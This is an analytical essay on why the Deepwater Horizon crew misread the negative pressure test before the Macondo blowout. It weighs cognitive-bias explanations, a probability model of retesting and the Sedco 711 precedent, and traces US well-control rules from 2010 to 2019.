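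The record contains some evidence that the men applied a double standard to two contradictory pressure readings. They spent more than an hour on the 1,400 psi reading and found a reason to discount it. They pumped a little seawater into the kill line to make sure it was full, but no witness described anyone asking why it read zero when the other gauge did not.

The Board also cited research suggesting that people accept a doubtful explanation more readily when a recognised leader supports it and the alternative would be costly. In a footnote, it acknowledged the obvious objection that missing a leak would cost far more than failing the test. It replied that people under the influence of confirmation bias give more weight to data that support their beliefs, but this assumes the bias that the argument was supposed to establish.

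### Fatigue and distraction

Tiredness is a simpler explanation, and the Board could neither establish it nor rule it out. In October 2009 Transocean moved all its North American crews to 21-day stays offshore. Some had previously worked 14-day stays. In a review of the rig's safety culture the following spring, one worker said of the last week of a stay, "you are so tired that you feel like a robot." On 20 April driller Dewey Revette, one of his assistants and the day-shift toolpusher were all on day 20, working twelve-hour shifts.

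To call fatigue a cause, the Board needed evidence that somebody was short of sleep or otherwise fatigued, and that this had impaired his work in a way that contributed to the blowout. It did not know how long or how well any of the men had slept, because many had died and others were not available for interview.

Jason Anderson, who offered the bladder effect explanation, was only on day six. He was due to leave the next day for another rig after almost a decade on the Deepwater Horizon, and the Board wondered whether leaving had taken an emotional toll on him but had no evidence that it had. Anderson and Vidrine were both on the night shift, which makes fatigue more likely, although they had only just come on duty. Fatigue may have made Revette less likely to question Anderson, but it is a weaker explanation for why everyone else agreed too.

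The visiting executives are also an unlikely cause. Witnesses said the tour spent about five minutes in the drill shack and Jimmy Harrell and Randy Ezell stayed about 15 minutes longer. The discussion continued long after the visitors left. The visitors may have interrupted the men while they were still dealing with the first odd readings, but the Board could not determine how much difference this made.

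### Hopkins on the group

*Decisões desastrosas* (Hopkins, 2022), the Portuguese edition of *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), tries to reconstruct how the situation looked to the men at the time. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, worked mainly from the inquiries' reports and the hearing transcripts. He thought the men found a failed test inconceivable and so kept testing until they got the confirmation they wanted.

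His most interesting evidence is a decision tree that BP's engineers in Houston drew for the last stages of the job. Diamonds marked questions with two possible answers, and boxes marked actions that led to a single next step. The engineers put the well's pressure tests in a box, with no path for a failed test. One of them later admitted that this was an omission. Brian Morel remembered a decision tree that did cover an unsuccessful test, though it may have been a different tree. The engineers surely knew that a test could fail, so the drawing is modest evidence. But they made it before the blowout, so hindsight could not have shaped it.

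Hopkins also blamed groupthink, in which members of a small group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. The Transocean crew had worked together for years, while BP's well site leaders came and went. Hopkins quoted an account of drilling culture in which nobody wants to be called a "worm", slang for someone who asks questions that seem stupid. He read the crew's amusement at Vidrine's worries as pressure to conform, and concluded that it was almost impossible for the BP men to judge the test independently.

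This goes too far. Vidrine had the final say and used it to insist on another test. Judge Barbier also doubted that the crew had treated Vidrine's concern as a joke. Hopkins noted that the men spent about three hours on a test that normally takes 45 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that they saw it as a formality.

Still, Hopkins identified a weakness in the way BP relied on the test. The engineers accepted some risk in the cement job partly because they expected a later test to catch any failure. The men who ran the test had heard that the cement job was a success, and this influenced how they interpreted the result. In JPT's *Group Decision Making*, the engineer Howard Duhon concluded that crews should assume a barrier has failed until a test proves that it works.

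The Board's and Hopkins's diagnoses are not independent. The Board cited Hopkins's book to support its analysis, and both drew heavily on the report of the National Commission's chief counsel.

### What the crew noticed and what they understood

*Everything was fine* (Roberts, Flin and Cleland, 2015) examines the accident in terms of situation awareness, which is noticing what is happening around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The three University of Aberdeen psychologists had already built a model of drillers' situation awareness from interviews and from watching crews in a well control simulator. They applied it to 317 pages from 11 investigation reports and transcripts, marking each passage that concerned a part of the model.

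They marked 139 passages about noticing, 153 about understanding and 52 about anticipating. In their reading, the crew saw many of the warning signs but did not understand them, partly because it wrongly believed that all the spacer was above the blowout preventer. This fits the instrument record well. Among the possible influences, experience came up 49 times, the work environment (which included the lack of procedures) 39 times and expectations 29 times. Distraction came up 11 times, fatigue four times and stress not at all.

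These numbers measure what investigators and lawyers chose to discuss, which may differ from what affected the crew. All four mentions of fatigue, for example, come from Ezell's testimony. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged this problem. A second person coded only the first test in two of the reports, and the two coders agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.738, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but one author coded the rest alone. A drilling rig operator sponsored the research.

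The larger difficulty is that attributing the mistake to poor situation awareness comes close to restating it. It is true that the men misread the well because they did not understand what was happening in it, but this leaves open whether they lacked the necessary knowledge or had it and resisted the conclusion.

According to the researchers' timeline, at about 5:20 p.m. a well site leader blamed the readings on a leak from the riser, but the toolpusher suspected a leak in the well. The Board found no testimony that the crew had considered a fault in the well. If the timeline is right, at least one person could conceive of such a fault, though Hopkins believed no one could. The toolpusher at that hour was apparently Wyman Wheeler, who went off duty soon after 6 p.m., before the discussion of the bladder effect. However, the two men were trying to explain a falling fluid level, and fluid escaping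 from a well is a different problem from oil coming in.

The paper's title comes from a phone call at about 9:20 p.m., in which Anderson told Ezell that the test had gone well. By then oil had been flowing into the well for half an hour. The call suggests that Anderson believed his explanation.

### Experiments on confirmation and time pressure

*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, a 2017 review, describes research in which software testers ran more tests that could confirm a program worked than tests that could expose a fault. This bias led to more defects in the finished software. The comparison with Macondo is imperfect because the crew's test did expose the fault, but they misread the result.

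Doctors reading evidence about a patient are a closer comparison. In a study of psychiatrists by Mendel and colleagues, 13 percent looked mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis, and they were more likely to be wrong than the others. If drillers are similar, individual bias alone is a poor explanation for why six men agreed, because most of them would have avoided it. They would also need something in common, such as the same missing knowledge or trust in the same colleague.

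*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which summarised that study, also reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from an AI system. In each round, half of the images had a time limit. The experts were more likely to follow the AI when its estimate matched their own earlier mistake. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI overall, but whether they followed it depended less on their earlier opinion.

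That last result is surprising, because one might expect people who are short of time to fall back on what they already believe. Earlier experiments had not settled the question either.

| Researchers | People or task | Effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and Granhag | Criminal investigators | They relied more on existing beliefs |
| Hernandez and Preston | Legal judgements made against a clock | More confirmation bias |
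| Salman and colleagues | Software testing | No significant increase in confirmation bias |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts with AI advice | Apparently less confirmation bias |

The tasks differ too much for the later experiments to count as failed replications of the earlier ones. But the results do not support a general rule that hurry makes people cling to their beliefs.

Research on related questions is also mixed. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* covers an experiment on framing, the tendency to take more risks when the same choice is described in terms of losses rather than gains. Time pressure strengthened the effect. Eye-tracking showed that people under pressure looked at less information and focused on what fitted the description they had been given.

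*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which high time pressure made people less willing to continue with a troubled project. In another experiment it covers, people choosing software searched for information best when they were under time pressure and had to write down their reasons. Nobody on the Deepwater Horizon had to write down why 1,400 psi was acceptable. Doing so might have exposed the gaps in the bladder effect theory.

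This evidence gives little support to the idea that Macondo's delays caused the misreading through confirmation bias. Experiments have not reliably shown that hurry increases the bias, and the men spent four times as long as usual on the test.

### Agreement from a colleague

A second opinion usually protects people from their own mistakes, but it can make a mistake harder to correct if the second person makes it too. In a study by Rosenbacke, physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections with advice from an AI system. When the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, almost no physicians changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts in their study became more confident when the AI agreed with them.

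Something similar may have happened in the drill shack. Anderson's explanation let Bob Kaluza and Vidrine keep believing that the cement was good, as they already expected. Revette's support then looked like further confirmation, but he and Anderson worked on the same crew and may well have learned the mistaken idea in the same place, in which case his support added little evidence.

These experiments are about agreement, however, and an AI system's estimate is not the same as the word of a respected colleague one has to keep working with. They are therefore weak evidence on whether Kaluza and Vidrine deferred to Anderson because of his standing. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* cites a survey of the Transocean crew, taken a few weeks before the blowout, in which 46 percent thought that the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. That might help explain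 silence among the crew's junior members, but it does not explain the behaviour of the BP men, who were not Transocean employees and had the authority to reject the test.

Hopkins proposed appointing a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group wants to do. He acknowledged that the psychologist Gary Klein had cited research in which appointed devil's advocates made no difference, but replied that the people in that research were arranging holiday schedules and would take objections more seriously if lives were at stake. He may be right, but his reply is an argument, not evidence. He also suggested a practice from American nuclear plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the plants brought in engineers who had no operating duties, so that they could stand back and help the operators make sense of odd readings. The men at Macondo lacked roughly this kind of help.

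### Near misses that look like successes

The Board's point about earlier kicks has experimental support. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer than the statistics justify. In one experiment, the researchers gave two groups the same data on how often a failure occurred, and gave one group an extra paragraph about past near misses. Since both groups knew the failure rate, the near misses were no reason to think the danger was smaller.

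*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people made riskier decisions when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Interpreting it as a disaster that almost happened can make them more careful. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* says the research is "unequivocal" that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. But it names the same three researchers as the leaders in the field, so some of the agreement is between papers by the same team.

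The crew were slow to notice the kick on 8 March. They could have taken it as a warning or as proof that they could handle the well. The experiments suggest that the second reaction was more likely, but there is no direct evidence of what the crew thought.

Near misses are also a better explanation for why people accept a danger than for why they fail to see one. Participants in experiments on near misses know there is a risk and decide whether to take it, whereas the men at Macondo seem to have believed that the well was sealed.

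### Bias, normalization of deviance or an ad hoc explanation?

Writers on Macondo often also cite normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own standards. As Hopkins recounts, Vaughan developed it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had worked badly in the cold on several earlier flights but had never failed completely. Over time NASA came to regard the partial failures as normal. It then launched Challenger on a colder day than any previous launch, the seals failed, and seven astronauts died.

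Normalization of deviance, confirmation bias and ad hoc explanation can all occur in the same accident, but each needs different evidence.

| Concept | What it describes | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc explanation | An explanation that people adopt, without independent support, to save a belief | Nobody had or sought separate evidence for it |
| Confirmation bias | How people seek and weigh evidence | They questioned unwelcome readings more than welcome ones |
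| Normalization of deviance | How a group's standards slip over many occasions | Earlier tests passed despite pressure that should have failed them |

The ad hoc use of the bladder effect is the best documented of the three, because the men's failure to look for separate evidence is enough to show it, without guessing what anyone was thinking.

Confirmation bias is a reasonable inference, supported mainly by the men's lack of curiosity about the zero pressure reading on the kill line. But they also checked the fluid level in the riser, repeated the bleeding and ran a further test when Vidrine was not satisfied, which a strongly biased group might not have done.

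Normalization of deviance is possible but unproven. If Anderson was right that such pressure appeared "all the time", crews may have been passing doubtful tests for years. But the only evidence is what he and Revette reportedly said, and the effect seems to have been new to Vidrine. It is also hard to show that the crew had drifted from a standard when neither company had written one down. Roberts and colleagues suggested that the crew came to see large volumes of returning fluid as normal during the test itself, but Vaughan did not mean a change over a few hours.

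Hopkins preferred the term "normalisation of warning signs", in which people find a harmless explanation for a sign of danger. His example was an Australian coal mine where water seeped from the coal as miners approached old flooded tunnels. People decided the coal was naturally wet, and four men drowned when the miners broke through into the tunnels. The term describes the bladder effect well, but it is closer to an ad hoc explanation than to Vaughan's slow change in standards.

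The way the rig handled mud that afternoon is better evidence of normalization. The crew pumped it straight to a supply ship, which made it hard to measure how much was coming out of the well. A Sperry Drilling employee who monitored the well objected, but a Transocean employee later testified that pumping to the boat was something the rig did. The habit weakened the crew's monitoring of the well, but it does not explain why they accepted the 1,400 psi reading.

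### From the laboratory to the drill shack

The experiments measure how large numbers of judgements shift when researchers change one condition, often under a time limit. At Macondo, a small group of experienced men debated a single reading for more than an hour, with their own lives at risk. Group discussion can correct a bias or entrench it, and none of these experiments reproduces the conditions at Macondo well enough to show which was more likely.

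It is also too easy to diagnose confirmation bias once the outcome is known. The men took three hours over the test, so critics can say that they kept going until they got the result they wanted, but if they had passed it in five minutes, critics could have said that they saw only what they expected. Because the diagnosis fits either case, it explains less than it seems to. People have also applied it widely. *BP's Failure to Debias*, a paper on corporate finance, attributes confirmation bias even to BP's investors, for neglecting public signs of trouble in the company's culture.

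The main alternative explanation is that the men who ran the test did not know enough. None of them was a graduate engineer, and nobody had trained them to interpret the test. Kaluza kept defending the bladder effect after the rig had sunk, when he could no longer have been protecting a belief that the cement was good. This suggests he really misunderstood the physics, although having accepted the theory gave him a new reason to defend it.

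On the telephone, Mark Hafle quickly saw that the two readings were inconsistent. Unlike the men on the rig, he was an engineer and, according to Judge Barbier, had expected a poor cement job. Either his training or his lower expectations could have made the difference, and his reaction does not show which.

An experiment could help separate lack of knowledge from confirmation bias. Researchers could show the Macondo readings to drillers and engineers who did not recognise the well, and tell half of each group that the cement job had succeeded and the other half that it was doubtful. If the drillers judged the test a success whatever they had heard about the cement, lack of knowledge would be the better explanation. If good news about the cement made both groups more willing to accept the test, that would be much stronger evidence of confirmation bias than the accident records can provide.

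## What a probability model of the decision shows

The men on the rig had to decide whether to stop or go on after a doubtful reading. Under a probability model, going on made sense only for someone with fairly extreme beliefs about the cement, though the model cannot show what the men actually believed. Even someone who accepted the bladder effect had good reason to test the well again.

### Where to set the cut-off

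Signal detection theory deals with decisions in which the same reading can come from a fault or from a sound system. Mammograms pose this problem because a harmless shadow can look like a tumour. The person deciding picks a cut-off and treats every reading beyond it as a fault. Passing a faulty case is a miss, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that when the readings from faulty and sound cases overlap, that person can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

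The best cut-off depends on how likely a fault is and what each error costs, a standard result that *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) sets out. Applied to a well, the rule is to fail the test if

(chance of the reading in a leaking well ÷ chance of it in a sound well) > (chance the well is sound ÷ chance it leaks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

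The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the reading points to a leak. The right side is the threshold that ratio has to meet. The threshold is higher if leaks are rare and lower if missing one would be very harmful.

Suppose 2 percent of wells leak and a miss costs 2,000 times as much as a false alarm. The right side is then 49 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.025. The crew should then treat the test as failed for any reading less than about 40 times as common in sound wells as in leaking ones.

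*Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when to act and when to escalate a problem, calls the cut-off "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". A poorly chosen cut-off can be expensive even in routine work. In an example from *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), a paper on inspecting structures for hidden damage, one alternative cut-off raised the expected cost by 34 percent, to €1.9 million.

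### A published cut-off for this test

*A Signal Detection Model to Interpret Safety Tests in Offshore Oil Drilling* (Tabibzadeh, von Winterfeldt and Meshkati, 2018) applies signal detection theory to the negative pressure test. The model uses the pressure that builds up after the crew has bled the well to zero, rather than the volume of fluid coming out, because gauges are more accurate than tank measurements. Measuring after the bleed also removes the effect of any misplaced spacer.

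The model covers two faults, a leak in the well and a leak in the annular preventer, so there are four possible states, with neither fault, either one alone, or both. For each faulty state, the crew would multiply its probability, given the reading, by the loss from wrongly passing the test, then add the results. If the total exceeds the expected loss from rejecting a sound well, they should declare the test failed.

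Four drilling experts helped supply the numbers. The conference slides by Tabibzadeh and colleagues give these results for a well like Macondo, with a 1 percent chance that the annular preventer leaks:

| Case | Chance that the well leaks | Cost of missing a well leak, as a multiple of a false alarm | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2% | 2,000 | 247 psi |
| Chance and cost both underrated | 0.001% | 300 | 837 psi |
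| Cost underrated a little more | 0.001% | 250 | None; any pressure passes |

At Macondo the pressure rebuilt to 1,262, 773 and 1,400 psi after the three bleeds, all far above the basic cut-off. Even a reading below 247 psi would not have been enough to pass the test, because the crew would still have had to open the well and watch for flow for several hours. They actually watched the kill line for half an hour.

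Underrating the chance of a leak raises the cut-off towards 1,400 psi. But the second row also treats a miss as relatively less serious, so it doesn't show how much each change raises the cut-off. Even with a leak rated 2,000 times less likely than in the basic case, and a miss rated much less serious, a reading of 1,400 psi should have counted as a failed test. Tabibzadeh and colleagues concluded that a misreading like this mostly comes from several biases acting together.

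The jump from 837 psi to no cut-off is odd and may be an artefact of the spreadsheet method used to solve the equation. If it is real, the assumed pressure distributions must make any given pressure at least 1/400 as likely in a sound well as in a leaking one. That is hard to reconcile with the physics, because a sound, properly bled well has no source for 1,400 psi.

The cost ratios are easier to judge in dollars. The slides put the cost of the blowout at $40 billion to $50 billion, so a ratio of 2,000 implies that a false alarm costs at least $20 million, which is the price of weeks of unnecessary repairs rather than a second test. A ratio of 250 implies a cost of at least $160 million, more than BP had spent on the entire well. It seems unlikely that anyone on the rig wanted to avoid a delay that much.

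However, they might have imagined a much smaller disaster. The slides also list Petrobras 36, a Brazilian platform lost in 2001 with eleven deaths, at a cost of $350 million. For someone expecting a loss of that size, a ratio of 250 implies that a false alarm costs $1.4 million, about the cost of a day and a half of Macondo's operations. A low ratio can come from worry about delay or from underestimating the disaster, and the model does not show which.

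Tabibzadeh and colleagues suggest that economic pressure could lead people to underrate the cost ratio, which would link cost pressure to the misreading, but their calculation does not test this. They also rank economic pressure third among the organisational influences on the test, behind personnel management and poor communication about uncertainty. Meshkati and Tabibzadeh (2014) had earlier complained, in *A Risk Analysis Study to Systematically Address the Critical Role*, that most risk analyses of offshore drilling do not fully address human and organisational factors.

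### How the bladder effect changes the odds

The published model assumes we know how often sound wells produce a given pressure. The bladder effect was a claim about that frequency. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference such a claim can make. The figures in this example are invented for illustration.

Take 10,000 wells, of which 2 percent, or 200, leak. Two percent is roughly what Donald Vidrine's 50 tests without a known failure would suggest. (A traditional rule of thumb for such records adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 52.) Suppose that pressure like that at Macondo appears in 90 percent of leaking wells and 1 percent of sound ones:

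- Leaking wells with the reading: 200 × 0.90 = 180
- Sound wells with the reading: 9,800 × 0.01 = 98
- Chance that a well with the reading leaks: 180 ÷ 278, or about 65 percent

Suppose instead that the crew believes a bladder effect produces the reading in 30 percent of sound wells. The number of sound wells with the reading rises from 98 to 2,940 in the crew's model, and its estimate of the chance of a leak falls to 180 ÷ 3,120, or about 6 percent.

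The explanation gives the crew no new information about the cement and only makes an alarming result seem normal. If "this happens all the time" meant that 90 percent of sound wells gave the reading, the reading would not be evidence of a leak, and the chance of one would stay at 2 percent.

The next table varies the two inputs that matter most. The reading still appears in 90 percent of leaking wells.

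| Chance of a leak before the test | Reading appears in 1% of sound wells | In 10% | In 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 65% | 16% | 6% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% | 25% |

Half-believing the bladder effect was enough to remove most of the alarm from the test result. Someone who gave the theory an even chance of being true, and initially put the chance of a leak at 2 percent, would raise that to only about 11 percent after the test.

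On the same figures, the explanation fitted Vidrine's own experience badly. If 30 percent of sound wells gave such readings, the chance of seeing none in 50 tests would be about one in 55 million. Having never seen one, he could not easily have believed the rate was above 6 percent, and at that rate the chance of a leak is about 23 percent. This assumes that his earlier tests resembled the one at Macondo and that the reading really was new to him.

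### What another test was worth

The whole operation cost about $1 million a day, so two more hours would have cost less than $100,000. The blowout cost BP alone about $65 billion. Even using a lower figure of $40 billion, a $100,000 test is worth running if it has more than a 2.5 in a million chance of preventing the disaster. The 6 percent chance of a leak that remains after accepting the bladder effect is more than 20,000 times that threshold.

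The conclusion also holds at the published model's lowest estimate. If only one well in 100,000 leaks, and 30 percent of sound wells give the reading, a well that gives it has about a 30 in a million chance of leaking, which is still twelve times the level at which another test is worth its cost.

This calculation favours testing too much because it assumes that every missed leak becomes a disaster, that a second test always finds the leak, and that the crew could foresee a loss no oil company had ever suffered. A more cautious version would use the $350 million loss of Petrobras 36, a 10 percent chance that a missed leak ends in disaster, and a 50 percent chance that the second test catches it. Another test is then worth its cost once the chance of a leak reaches about 0.6 percent. A 6 percent chance is still ten times too high to proceed without one. Neither calculation includes the eleven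 deaths, which would strengthen the case for testing.

The usefulness of a second test depends on how the crew ran it. If they changed nothing, whatever caused the first reading would probably cause it again. If they first cleared out the spacer and checked both lines, and the test again failed 90 percent of leaking wells and 1 percent of sound ones, a failure would raise the chance of a leak from 6 percent to 85 percent, and a clean result would lower it to 0.6 percent.

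The zero on the kill line gave the men little reason to lower their estimate, because the line may well have been blocked.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The percentages in the Bayesian example are invented, and Tabibzadeh and colleagues' experts supplied theirs after the blowout, when everyone knew that 1,400 psi had meant a leak. The figure of 247 psi is therefore not independent evidence that the test had failed. The case for testing again is stronger because it holds for most plausible inputs. But someone who started from a 0.1 percent chance of a leak and fully believed in the bladder effect would raise that to 0.3 percent. Under the cautious cost estimates, that person could reasonably proceed without another test.

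Drilling crews do not work out likelihood ratios, so the model is a poor description of how the men thought. But there is evidence that people's cut-offs shift when faults are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, which includes looking for tumours in scans and weapons in baggage. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to report that nothing was there, but no worse at telling targets from other things. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

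Some of that shift is rational, because a reader should demand more evidence of a rare fault. But the cut-off should be lower when a miss would do serious harm, and Lynn and colleagues report that people do not easily adjust for the consequences of errors in such experiments. A crew that has seen only passes might well also demand too much evidence of a fault. However, these experiments involve quick, repeated judgements of images rather than a long discussion of one gauge. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes research in which rarity instead made people more willing to report a target, depending on the feedback they received.

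Tabibzadeh and colleagues meant for companies to calculate a cut-off for their own wells. An engineer could do this days before the test, so nobody would need to do the arithmetic on the rig floor, and the cut-off would be set before anyone had a reading to explain away.

The hardest objection to answer is that stopping work has drawbacks of its own. With a threshold of 2.5 in a million, a crew could hardly ever stop testing, and no company could drill that way. Under the same invented figures, even a perfectly clean first test leaves a 0.2 percent chance of a leak, about 800 times the threshold, so the crew would have to repeat it. Each repeat also means more work on a live well, and people who hear too many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

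The cautious threshold of 0.6 percent avoids this problem. Under it, a crew goes on after a clean test and stops after a reading like Macondo's, even if they believe in the bladder effect. The crew can also treat some anomalies more seriously than others. An unexpected pressure while pumping cement may have dozens of harmless causes, but the negative pressure test exists to find out whether pressure returns.

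## What other wells show, before and after

A single accident cannot show how often crews explain away a bad pressure test. When a crew does so on a sound well, there is no blowout, so nobody investigates. The closest comparisons are three incidents from the eight months before the Macondo blowout, two on other wells and one at Macondo. US rules and accident figures since 2010 also allow a comparison of drilling before and after the negative pressure test became compulsory.

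### The near miss on Sedco 711

On 23 December 2009 the crew of Sedco 711, another Transocean rig, was preparing a Shell well in the North Sea for production. A valve low in the well held back the oil and gas. According to Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711*, a critical trade-press article, the valve had passed a pressure test from above and then a negative pressure test. The crew then replaced the mud with seawater, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew would do four months later. The valve failed and the well began to flow.

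Mud came up over the rig floor, followed by gas. Fox News' *Safety Warning Preceded Gulf Rig Blast*, which carried a Wall Street Journal account of Transocean's internal documents, describes workers scrambling to the lifeboats. The crew stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer, then a set of rams. They regained control before the gas could ignite, and nobody was hurt.

The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought the two incidents were identical in the ways that mattered. Both crews had underbalanced the well and were handling the returning fluid in a way that made it hard to measure. Both blamed early signs of a kick on other work on the rig. Both had also relaxed after the negative pressure test. The chief counsel quoted an investigation's description of the North Sea crew as "blinkered" by the test.

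The valve on Sedco 711's North Sea well seems to have passed its test and failed later, while the Macondo well failed its test and the men misread the result. The Sedco 711 case therefore shows that a barrier can fail soon after a real pass, and that a crew may stop watching for trouble after a pass.

### The warning that did not reach the Gulf

Transocean issued two advisories about the incident. The first, dated 5 April 2010, amended the part of its well control handbook on completion, the work of preparing a drilled well for production. Before replacing a heavy fluid with a lighter one, a crew now had to work out five things:

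- how much fluid it would pump
- how fast it would pump it
- where the boundaries between the fluids would be at each stage
- what U-tube pressures would result
- when the well would become underbalanced

The advisory also warned crews against becoming complacent after a well passed a negative pressure test. The second advisory, on 14 April, was longer and warned that "tested barriers can fail". Transocean sent it only to its North Sea staff, under a title about completion work. Its operations manager for the Gulf of Mexico admitted that people involved in drilling might not read an advisory with that title.

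Accounts differ on how widely Transocean shared news of the incident. The company told a committee of the British Parliament that the first advisory went to all its installations. The chief counsel found that Transocean had put the document on an electronic platform that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could open, but had not told them it was there. These two accounts are compatible, but the chief counsel also described an effort aimed at the North Sea, which is harder to reconcile with a report carried by Fox News that Transocean held conference calls with managers across its fleet of nearly 150 rigs. The chief counsel found no evidence that anyone connected with the Deepwater Horizon knew of the incident before 20 April.

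Transocean replied that the incident was irrelevant to Macondo because it happened during completion, in another sea, and involved a different kind of barrier. The Commission dismissed these as "largely cosmetic differences". Transocean also argued that the advisory only restated good practice that the crew already knew, but the Commission's chief counsel pointed out that there was no evidence the crew had taken any of the five steps on 20 April. Paul Johnson, Transocean's rig manager for the Deepwater Horizon, testified that he had not known that monitoring the displaced volume was not enough on its own.

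The investigators' argument is stronger, because a crew has to notice a leaking barrier whether it is a valve or cement. The advisory might also have helped with the test, since the U-tube calculation would have given the crew the drill pipe pressure to expect before bleeding. But none of the five steps explained what it means when pressure returns after bleeding.

The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also did not share the lesson widely. It investigated, wrote to Shell about its duty to keep wells sound, and was satisfied with the companies' response. Offshore Engineer complained that neither Shell nor the regulator published any details, and that the incident became public only in August 2010. Britain already required a "safety case" for every installation, a document in which the company identifies the risks and shows how it will control them. The National Commission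 recommended a similar system for the United States, but the Sedco 711 incident happened under Britain's, which is a reason not to expect too much from such a system.

### A warning that did arrive

BP circulated the lessons of Macondo's own kick of 8 March 2010, which gives some reason to doubt that better communication would have prevented the blowout. Ten days after the kick, BP sent its Gulf drilling staff a document telling them to discuss any change in the signs of a kick, "no matter how subtle", and to accept some false alarms. BP also called for better communication with Houston. John Guide told the well site leaders to "up their game" and spoke to Transocean's and Sperry Drilling's people about watching the well more closely.

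Dewey Revette and Steve Curtis had been on duty for the March kick, and both took part in the discussion of the test on 20 April. Guide later conceded that the team's extra attention had apparently lasted only until the negative pressure test. A six-week-old warning about their own well did not make the men suspicious of the 1,400 psi reading, so a memo about a valve in the North Sea might not have either.

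Still, the chief counsel thought the March lessons lost their effect because BP had directed them at drilling, which was over by 20 April. The Sedco 711 advisories were about replacing mud with seawater after a test, so they were closer to the work under way that day.

The Montara blowout began off northern Australia on 21 August 2009, also after the crew had cemented the production casing. Oil and gas entered through the cemented bottom of the casing and flowed into the Timor Sea for ten weeks, at between 400 and 1,500 barrels a day. Investigators found that having a barrier in place had given people on the rig an "unwarranted level of comfort".

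This relaxed attitude had some basis in experience. The chief counsel cited a 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf, only one of which was associated with abandoning a well, the stage Macondo had reached. But the chief counsel also cited industry figures showing that 19 of 34 losses of well control in US waters from 1992 to 2002 came from flows around the outside of the casing that were linked to cementing.

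### What the rules have required since 2010

Three days before the blowout, BP's Brian Morel asked his colleagues whether federal rules addressed negative pressure tests, because he could not find any specifics. No requirement existed until the government introduced one for all wells in an interim rule that October.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), a new agency that had taken over offshore safety, issued the final version. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012) limited the test to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed and wells whose casing hangs from a support at the seabed. It also required a mechanical barrier in the last string of casing, in addition to the cement.

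In 2016 BSEE gathered its well control requirements into one set of rules. eCFR's *Well Operations and Equipment*, the government's online text of the regulations as of July 2026, shows no later amendment to the section on pressure tests. The main requirements are:

- **Before the test:** The company must get the regulator's approval for its procedure and its pass criteria, and again if it changes either. Two barriers must already be in place.
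- **If anything looks wrong:** The company must investigate any sign of failure immediately. The rule gives pressure build-up and flow as examples.
- **If the investigation confirms a failure:** The company must fix the problem, notify the regulator immediately, and get approval for the retest.
- **Afterwards:** The company must record all results, show them to the regulator on request, and document the successful test in its final report on the well.

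A separate section requires approval before a crew replaces heavy mud with a fluid too light to hold back the reservoir. The company has to submit a step-by-step procedure, including how the crew will measure the fluid going in and coming out.

These rules would have required BP to do much of what it left undone, including writing down a pass criterion, and would have made it harder to change the procedure at the last minute. But read literally, they require a company to notify the regulator only after its own investigation confirms a failure. That duty would not have covered the Macondo crew, who mistakenly attributed the pressure to the bladder effect.

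An approved pass criterion narrows the gap only if it is a good one. The criterion Guide and Morel had in mind left out pressure, and regulators in 2010 could not be relied on to notice the omission. In the week before the blowout, officials approved three BP applications that listed about 26 barrels of cement for the production casing, when BP planned to pump 60.

The rule on barriers is probably the stronger protection, because it still works if the crew misreads the test. It requires the crew to set a second barrier just above the lowest section of casing before testing. At Macondo, oil coming up inside the casing would have had to get past that barrier as well as the cement. However, a passed test is then weaker evidence that the cement is sound, since the second barrier could be holding back the pressure by itself. A mechanical barrier can also fail after passing its test, as one did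 on Sedco 711.

### Revisions from 2019 to 2026

Later governments have loosened and tightened other parts of the 2016 rule. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) revised the requirements for drilling margins, real-time monitoring and blowout preventer tests, among others. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline, *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, cites reports that the agency had by then granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule. The figure covers the whole rule, so it isn't evidence that companies were skipping negative pressure tests.

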